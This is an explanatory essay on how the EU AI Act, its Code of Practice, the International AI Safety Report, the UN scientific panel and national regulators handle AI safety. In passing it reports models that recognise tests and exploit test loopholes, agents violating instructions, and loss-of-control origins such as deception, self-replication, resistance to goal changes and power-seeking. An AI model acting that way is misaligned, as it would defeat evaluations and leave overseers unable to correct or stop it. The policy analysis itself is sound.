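# How the EU, the UN and national regulators govern AI safety: shared evidence, different assumptions

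## The institutions, their powers and the evidence they share

AI safety governance consists of the laws, public bodies and official reports through which governments try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It involves national governments, the European Union and the United Nations. EU laws bind the union's 27 member states, while nearly all states debate AI safety at the UN, but no UN body can give orders to a company. These institutions now have much the same scientific summaries of AI risk, but their rules differ considerably. The EU has one long statute enforced by fines, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the UN has principles and a forum. These differences come partly from economic interests and constitutional traditions, and partly from different beliefs about where harm comes from, a question the research summaries do not settle.

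### General-purpose models and national borders

Much recent rule-making concerns general-purpose AI models. A model is the core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted, using large amounts of data and computing power, until it turns inputs into useful outputs. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Lawyers distinguish the model from the AI system, the finished product that a person uses. One language model may be used in a chatbot, a coding assistant and a program that sorts job applications, each of which is a separate system. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

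The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that these models form the basis for systems "used in Europe and worldwide". A developer in California can offer the same model on the same day to a bank in Frankfurt and a hospital in Nairobi, and both get any weakness it has. If the developer publishes the model for download, no regulator can recall the copies. The harm may also cross borders, since a criminal who uses a model to attack a computer network can live in a different country from both the developer and the victim.

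A single state can therefore address only part of the problem. The state where the developer has its offices has authority over its staff and computers, while a state where customers live can set conditions for sale. The EU relies mainly on controlling access to its market. According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers companies inside and outside the EU that place a system or model on the EU market, and a foreign provider of a general-purpose model generally has to appoint a representative in the EU first. But the Act does not cover research and prototyping before release, or systems that developers design exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

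### The shared evidence

In a synthesis report, appointed experts summarise existing research for policymakers. Climate policy has relied on such reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for decades. For AI there are two main ones. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its second edition appeared on 3 February 2026. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN under General Assembly resolution 79/325.

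Neither report creates duties for anyone. The reports spare each ministry the work of sifting a fast-growing literature and give negotiators a common vocabulary. Legislatures can respond to the same finding in different ways. If a report finds good evidence that some models give real help to a person attempting a cyberattack, a legislature may oblige the developer to test and restrict the model, raise the penalty for the attacker, make hospitals and power companies secure their networks, or wait for more evidence.

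The EU also receives advice from its own scientific panel, whose name is easily confused with the UN Panel's. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the EU panel as a group of 60 independent experts who support the enforcement of the AI Act. Unlike the UN Panel, it has a legal role, since its formal alerts can lead the Commission to place a particular model under the Act's stricter rules.

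### The AI Act in two parts

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers of risk and separately regulates general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no reference to general-purpose AI, as Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The final law therefore has rules for models beside a structure that the Commission had designed around uses.

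The tiers, in the European Commission's outline, run as follows.

- Prohibited practices: nine in all, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- High-risk systems: those that score exams, sort CVs, decide on credit, assess evidence for the police or examine visa applications, as well as safety components of products such as surgical robots. Providers must assess risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible.
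- Systems with a transparency risk: a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and deepfakes must carry a label.
- Everything else, such as spam filters and video games, for which the Act adds no rules.

All four concern risks "associated with specific uses of AI", in the phrase of the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*.

EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, though the European Commission notes exemptions from these documentation duties for some open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which EU law defines as a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. (The International AI Safety Report uses the same term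 for harm from AI's wide use in society, such as effects on work.) The Commission is concerned about attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once the computing power used to train it passes a set threshold. Providers can show that they meet the model rules by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means that the Commission accepts.

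The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable in July 2026. The dates below reflect both the amended application clause, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 113*, and the transitional periods for products already on sale.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices; AI literacy duties |
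| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model rules, with fines; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; machine-readable marking for generative systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models on sale before August 2025 |
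| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The legislators postponed them because the technical standards that set out how companies can comply were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment bodies. As a result, the rules for models, which were not in the 2021 proposal, have reached full enforcement sixteen months before the high-risk rules, which were the focus of that proposal.

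According to the recitals of the Omnibus, none of this reduces the level of protection that the Act seeks. That is true of the final standard, but hardly of the period before it applies. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by a CV-sorting program can rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, but not on the Act's high-risk duties. Even after that, those duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

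### What each body can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the model rules through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

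It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. It employs more than 125 people, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, but that figure includes units for robotics, health and innovation policy. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

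National authorities in the member states supervise most AI systems, as distinct from models. The Omnibus moved part of this work to the AI Office, which now supervises systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

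Governments outside the EU have the same basic power to legislate and punish but use it differently. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute by early 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order provided for developers of certain high-capability models to share safety test results with the government, but the second Trump administration rescinded it in 2025 (Coringrato, *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2025). Presidents can thus impose and remove such duties without Congress. Several states have passed their own laws, including California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to mitigate risks. The UK chose in 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators, who interpret five common principles within their own fields. China has binding measures for particular kinds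 of service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China leads much of the work. For instance, companies must carry out a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public.

The United Nations can commission reports, adopt resolutions and bring governments together. It cannot inspect a developer or order a model off the market. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* describes UN processes as serving coordination and the development of shared principles, without creating binding global rules. Examples are the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that resolution 79/325 created together with the UN Panel. States could still negotiate a binding treaty at the UN. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, already has such a treaty,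 the Framework Convention on AI, but it places duties on the states that join and reaches companies only through those states' laws.

Government testing institutes have technical expertise but little legal authority. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Both test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, under agreements with the developers. Their governments set them up as technical bodies without regulatory powers, so they cannot demand a model or fine a company for withholding one.

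| Body | Legal force | What it regulates or examines | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Binding EU law | General-purpose models and some systems | Fines, corrective measures |
| National authorities in the EU | Binding EU law | Most other AI systems | Penalties under national rules |
| United Nations | Resolutions, reports, debate | No company or product | None |
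| US federal government | Existing sector laws; executive orders | Particular sectors; federal agencies | Those in existing laws |
| US states, such as California | Binding state law | Varies; large developers under SB 53 | Civil penalties |
| UK regulators | Existing sector laws; non-binding AI principles | Uses of AI in their own fields | Those in existing laws |
| Chinese regulators | Binding national measures | Particular kinds of AI service | Administrative penalties |
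| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Agreements with developers | Frontier models | None |

### Institutional assumptions

An institutional assumption is a premise that a body's rules depend on but do not test. For example, a law that regulates the uses of AI is based on the assumption that harm arises where somebody applies a system, while a law that regulates models is based on the assumption that harm arises from what the model can do.

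The AI Act considers both a system's purpose and a model's capabilities. It classifies a system as high-risk according to its "intended purpose", as older EU product safety law does. The same language model can therefore be used in a video game that falls in the lowest tier and in a recruitment tool that falls in the high-risk tier. For the most advanced models, however, the European Commission bases its argument on capability. It argues that such a model could enable a biological attack or escape human control, whatever product contains it.

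Some cases support each premise. Nobody can tell from a language model alone whether an employer's software will turn away older applicants, since that depends on the data, the job and the manager who reads the ranking. But a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous is a hazard whether its developer sells it as a tutor or as a coding assistant, and a list of intended purposes would not identify that hazard. A model that finds flaws in software is harder to classify. It helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, so the harm depends on both the capability and who has access. The European Commission writes that models could carry systemic risks if they are "very capable or widely used", so use also matters in the part of the law that regulates models.

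Ebers (2024) asks whether the model rules contradict the Act's risk-based approach, under which the strictness of a rule should match the size of the risk. The answer depends largely on how one defines risk. The two are compatible if a dangerous capability is a risk in itself, but the model rules apply too early if risk exists only once somebody puts a system to a particular use.

In the United States, the same distinction has become a dispute about who may legislate. According to the University of Turku, the White House proposed in March 2026 that states keep their authority over consumer protection but lose the right to regulate model development. Under that plan, a state could still protect its residents against some harmful applications but could not require a developer to make the model itself safer.

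The premise also affects which findings an authority can use. If a model completes most steps of a cyberattack in a laboratory test, an authority that supervises models has reason to act before anyone is harmed. An authority that supervises recruitment software learns little from that test and needs to know how applicants fared.

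## How the two international reports are made

Ministers and regulators usually rely on synthesis reports rather than the original studies of AI risk. The content of these reports depends on who commissioned them, who wrote them, which evidence the writers accepted and who could change the text. The International AI Safety Report and the report of the UN Panel differ on most of these points, but neither group of writers has a mandate to tell governments what to do.

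### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrows the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out four topics that the first edition covered (bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright), partly to complement the work of the UN Panel, which had not yet met when the scope was set.

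Bengio and colleagues credit more than 100 experts. A team of just over 30 wrote the text, led by Bengio as Chair and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The other experts were advisers, including senior researchers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

The second edition uses scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence published before December 2025, about two months before its release. The quality of the evidence varies by risk. For example, there are solid data on the harm from AI-generated media, whereas much of what researchers know about future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The edition also includes forecasts that the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030.

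Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went for review to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers took up comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the content. The Chair has ultimate responsibility.

The government nominees gave only technical feedback. They could point out errors but could not remove a finding because their government disliked it. Sending a nominee did not mean that a government accepted the findings, so the common description of the report as "backed by" some 30 countries and organisations overstates their support.

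The US government did not back the report. The United States is not among the 29 countries with a nominee, although China is, and Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The 2025 edition had carried the name of the US Department of Commerce, which did not reply to a request for comment on the change. American researchers remained heavily involved, however. Writers from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on the text, and the largest American developers reviewed it. The government's absence probably changed the content little, but it may affect the report's influence, since most leading developers are American companies.

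The report appears about once a year, before the international AI summits. The 2026 edition came out shortly before the summit in India. Two interim updates had appeared since the first edition because the field was changing quickly.

### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly adopted its founding text, resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel's members must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs whenever they consider them necessary. Their subject is the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which is far broader than frontier AI.

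Under the resolution, the Secretary-General issued an open call for candidates and recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The criteria were expertise, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The two co-chairs must come from a developed and a developing country. The members elected Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The United States, China and Germany have two members each.

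Governments choose advisers but not authors for the International AI Safety Report. At the UN, they appoint the authors, who then write without government involvement. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the UN arrangement as a compromise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted more say over nominations and a way for governments to guide the Panel's administration. Countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side of this dispute, but his account fits the final text, which includes no step for governments to approve a report.

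The resolution also does not specify how the Panel should work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting, in March 2026, that they would have to settle their own working methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment within a few months (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They finished in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

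Such a short period left little room for outside review. The UN Panel says its preliminary report lays the ground for wider consultation with external experts, whereas Bengio and colleagues completed theirs before publication. The Panel's 386 references include journal articles, preprints, UN documents, news stories and company publications. Its account of frontier models' cybersecurity capabilities, for example, relies partly on Anthropic's technical report about its own Mythos model. There may have been no other source for events in the weeks before the Panel's report. The Panel could include data from as late as May 2026, five months after the other report's cut-off.

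The members reached agreement by "broad consensus". No member has to endorse every point, and together they affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". One member therefore cannot block a finding, but readers cannot tell which findings a minority rejected or how large that minority was.

The Panel may not deal with military AI, and successive drafts of the resolution made this exclusion stricter. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. Under the draft of 24 June 2025, the resolution itself did "not touch" military uses. The draft of 17 July extended the limit to the Panel's activities, and the General Assembly kept that wording. The members have therefore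 left out lethal autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology.

That boundary is hard to draw in practice, because a model that finds a flaw in an operating system can help a criminal, a software company or an army. The International AI Safety Report also has no chapter on military AI, though it discusses hackers with links to states.

Thematic briefs let the Panel react between annual reports. It released the first as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the preliminary report (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The members plan others on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The Council on Foreign Relations says briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual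 reports, so a regulator should probably give them less weight until a full report confirms their findings. The next full report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page).

### The comparison with the climate panel

Both AI reports are partly modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but they leave out its most distinctive step, in which governments approve the summaries for policymakers. Governments also help define the IPCC's questions and review its drafts, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the full reports.

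| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Governments help define each assessment |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members and hear updates from the co-chairs | Review drafts and approve summaries |
| Last word on the text | Writers, under the Chair | Members, by broad consensus | Scientists for the reports, governments for the summaries |
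| Interval | About one year | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |

The most obvious benefit of skipping government approval is speed. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months, according to the UN Panel. An assessment that took six years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. But approval isn't the only reason the IPCC is slow. The equivalent body for biodiversity also submits its summaries to governments for approval, yet its cycle takes three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

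Without an approval step, governments also cannot bargain over the wording. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the politics of climate change have made approval in the IPCC increasingly difficult. If the International AI Safety Report had needed the consent of every government that commented on it, the American refusal in 2026 could have delayed or weakened the text. Instead, the report appeared before the summit, and the United States was free to ignore it.

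The main drawback of that freedom is that governments can dispute the findings more easily. A government that has approved a statement about the climate cannot easily dispute it in the next round of negotiations, because its own officials accepted the words. No government has approved the findings of either AI report, so an official who dislikes one can truthfully answer that it is the opinion of some experts. The AI reports also receive less scrutiny than those of the climate and biodiversity bodies, whose long cycles leave time for extensive review of the drafts.

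Governments still have some influence over the UN Panel. They appoint its members, can comment when the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and may decide on its future in the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel also depends on voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the preliminary report with money or in kind. This influence is weaker than a right to approve the text, but also less visible. A government unhappy with the UN Panel could oppose its renewal, whereas in the IPCC it would have to object to particular words in front of other governments.

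### What the reports find

Both reports focus on the same central problem, the evidence dilemma. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures that are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel puts more weight on the risk of delay. It says that governments need evidence for consequential decisions but may get it too late to act.

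The difference in emphasis matters for legislation. In the first version, a bad law and a late law are both serious mistakes, and the legislature has to judge which is worse. The second version gives more support to early action. Neither group can settle scientifically which mistake is worse, because the answer depends on how a country weighs a lost economic opportunity against a disaster that may never happen.

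Bengio and colleagues had the dilemma in mind when they chose their subject, and concentrated on frontier risks because scientists understand them least. The gaps in evidence in their report are therefore not typical of AI research as a whole. Data on biased recruitment software, for instance, would fall outside the report's scope.

The groups also agree that testing lags behind capability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. Models also now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. The UN Panel adds practical causes: test questions and answers leak into training data, models score almost perfectly on many older tests, and new tests that require a model to carry out tasks are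 expensive to build. Governments also mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

The Panel nevertheless considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests in realistic environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. These measures would shorten the delay before evidence becomes available, though monitoring can only reveal a problem once people are using the model.

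On other subjects the two texts diverge, mostly because of their different mandates.

| Subject | Bengio and colleagues | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant areas | The risk grows as AI agents gain autonomy; reliable methods of control are lacking |
| Biological weapons | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out help for novices | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is poorly understood |
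| Employment | No overall effect so far; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers | About 15 percent relative decline for US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs; almost no effect in Danish data |
| Language | Models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data | The world has over 7,000 languages, and developers optimise models for a small fraction |
| Children | No separate chapter | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries had images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes |
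| Concentration of power | A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop | The US has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 percent |

The two reports disagree less about loss of control than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The UN Panel also discusses smaller failures, such as an agent violating its instructions, and concludes that evidence of these is accumulating. Five months of new research also separate the two reports, and agents improved quickly in that time.

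The UN Panel pays attention to language partly for reasons of fairness, but language also directly affects safety. In one study the Panel cites, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned a statement that a patient had received intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A regulator that relied on English-language tests could therefore approve a model whose safeguards fail for much of the world's population.

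The Panel similarly includes inequality in its report, and distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to inspect, adapt or influence it. Most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The Panel also gives much more space to benefits than Bengio and colleagues, who acknowledge benefits and uneven adoption only briefly. It reports, for example, that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and that this prevented blindness because a care network was already there to treat them.

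Some of the UN Panel's conclusions go beyond summarizing research. Its members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that regulators should shift their focus from moderating content to the design of the systems that spread it. They also assume that the UN is the world's leading venue for dealing with cross-border dangers this large, and they call a UN-based platform for dialogue with developers "one promising option". The report's evidence does not test this assumption about the UN's role. A government that prefers to work through the OECD or bilateral agreements could reject it while accepting all of the report's scientific findings.

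### Agreement and independent confirmation

Two international bodies can reach the same conclusion without the second independently confirming the first. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who coordinates the secretariat of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, encouraged readers to treat the Panel's findings as confirmation. In the Panel's press release (2026), he said that the facts about unequal benefits were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

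The Panel's members summarised and assessed other people's studies, as their mandate requires, but did not verify the measurements by repeating them.

The two reports also share people and sources. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, and at least two more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN Panel cites that report in at least seven passages, including those on how governance is fragmented and how safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. The Panel's chapter on governance also cites it as the source for the evidence dilemma, so the Panel's statement of the dilemma largely repeats the one in the International AI Safety Report.

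Two groups that read the same studies can repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from two teams that tested the same models separately. A mistake by one of those teams would probably not recur in the other's work. Both reports could repeat the findings of a flawed but widely cited experiment on deceptive models, and a legislator who counted the reports as two pieces of evidence would count that experiment twice.

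The agreement still has some value. Most members of the UN Panel had no listed role in the earlier report, and they come from a wider range of disciplines and countries, including Russia, Iran and several African states. They could have rejected its conclusions but did not. Their agreement resembles a favourable peer review by a varied group, and it makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings as the view of a few Western specialists. The Panel also adds information on children, language and access to computing power, because it draws on literature that Bengio and colleagues mostly left aside. The earlier report therefore offers little to compare with the Panel's findings on those subjects.

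### The independence of the experts

During the negotiations on the UN Panel, governments disagreed about their own influence but broadly agreed that the experts had to be independent of large technology companies. But four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke therefore doubts that the Panel can escape the industry's influence, and he notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

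The UN requires candidates for the Panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must continue to do so. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise, as UN experts, not to accept instructions from any government or other source. No more than two members may have the same employer, which prevents one company from building a bloc. The United Nations University employs the staff who help with editing and drafting, but they answer to the Panel on content.

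These rules guard better against direct orders than against conflicts of interest. An employee can receive no instructions and still know which conclusions would harm their employer. The UN General Assembly's resolution requires disclosure, but it does not oblige the UN to publish what members disclose or require members to withdraw from discussions that concern their employers. The limit per employer does not restrict the number of members from the industry as a whole. However, four people out of 40 cannot dictate a broad consensus, and in the preliminary report the members criticise the concentration of power in a few firms and the developers' control over safety testing.

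McNeil (2026) raises a different objection in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. He argues that the Panel's claims to independence "require further substantiation", but he is concerned less with the members' employers than with the questions they ask. In his view, deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is a political choice, and he finds that the Panel shares the UN's long-standing assumption that countries should adopt AI to develop. If he is right, stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not solve the problem, because a panel with no company employees could start from the same assumption.

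The International AI Safety Report separates the roles more clearly. Companies comment on a draft, but none of the listed writers gives a large AI company as an affiliation. The report depends on governments and research institutes. Its secretariat consists of staff from the UK AI Security Institute, which needs the developers' cooperation for its own tests, and from Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio belongs to.

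Much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies, so excluding their staff altogether would leave the reports less informed. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and outsiders often cannot examine the most advanced ones. The International AI Safety Report uses company staff as reviewers, which gives its writers access to some of that knowledge without giving the companies a share in the final decision. At the UN, the four company employees have the same say over the text as any other member, and their terms run until 2029.

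## How the EU turns scientific findings into legal duties

The two international reports are not legally binding, so a finding about AI risk affects a developer in the EU only if a legal text gives it force. The AI Act provides two ways to do this. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025 to explain what the Act requires for general-purpose models, and the EU scientific panel can warn the Commission about a particular model.

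### The open terms of the AI Act

Article 55 of the Act sets out the duties for models with systemic risk in four short points. It requires model evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" but does not specify which tests to run, which capabilities are dangerous or how much risk is too much. A developer with only this text could not tell whether it must test a model's ability to copy itself to another server.

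The definitions give little more guidance. Systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. That comparison and the state of the art both shift with every new generation of models, so somebody has to keep establishing what the best models can do and how to measure it. The legislators left this to codes of practice and told the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, without saying whose science to rely on.

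The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills part of the gap by defining the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Model evaluations must meet this standard, which is higher than "best practice", meaning whatever providers of such models accept among themselves. A company therefore cannot defend an outdated test by showing that its competitors use it too.

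The AI Office can assess companies that sign the Code against its measures. Other companies have to show that they comply with the Act in their own way, which *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes as possibly more burdensome and time-consuming. For signatories, the Code's measures therefore work much like legal duties, although following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

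### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, according to the European Commission, and appointed 13 independent experts to write the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within companies. Euronews (2024) reported about 1,000 attendees at the opening meeting on 30 September, including model developers and companies that build on their models.

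All participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The European Commission also invited developers, as the main addressees of the Code, to separate workshops with the chairs. It promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening meeting. In it, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed six systemic risks:

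- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- the automated use of models for AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

They also planned to attach key performance indicators to the measures, so that a company could see exactly what would count as compliance.

Much of this changed in the following months. By March 2025 the drafters had received 427 submissions to the original consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They dropped the performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. In the final version, discrimination is no longer a risk that every signatory must assess, and the definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models on their own.

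The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. At the time, technology companies were pressing the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Shared authors and missing citations

Five of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs also had a listed role in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

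| Person | Role in the report of January 2025 | Role in drafting the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Rishi Bommasani | Member of the writing group | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Chair, governance risk mitigation |
| Nuria Oliver | Nominee of Spain on the advisory panel | Co-chair, transparency and copyright |

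The report's chair and its lead writer ran the working group on technical safeguards together. Juha Heikkilä, the EU's nominee on the report's advisory panel, worked at the AI Office.

The two texts were also written at the same time. The report was finished on 5 December 2024, three weeks after the first draft of the Code came out. When the Code's drafters chose their first list of risks, they could consult the interim edition of May 2024 but not the full report. Some of the drafters were also writing the report, so they knew what it would contain.

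Even so, Samwald and colleagues cite no synthesis report in the final safety chapter, including its recitals and appendices. The only outside study they name is a RAND report on protecting models from theft. In the drafts, the chairs acknowledged only the "evolving literature on AI governance" and international approaches in general. They could not have cited the UN Panel's work because the Panel did not exist yet.

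Some of the same people worked on both the report and the Code, so the report probably influenced the Code, but the texts cannot prove it. Both also share an older source, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments named misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI. The EU's legislators then mentioned unintended issues of control in recital 110 of the AI Act, several months before the first full report, so loss of control would probably have entered the Code even without the report.

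A synthesis report could still gain some legal weight. When signatories list possible risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the EU scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative. If the AI Office endorsed the International AI Safety Report, signatories would have to consider relevant information from it too.

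### Loss of control, from the report to the Code

The International AI Safety Report 2025 has chapters on 13 risks, ranging from fake content to copyright infringement. Samwald and colleagues picked out four that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each has a close counterpart in the report, but the drafters made the selection themselves, partly for legal reasons. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and bias and effects on employment can come from ordinary models.

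The first draft had a single line on loss of control, which referred to the "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". The final definition covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and adds a list of possible origins, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

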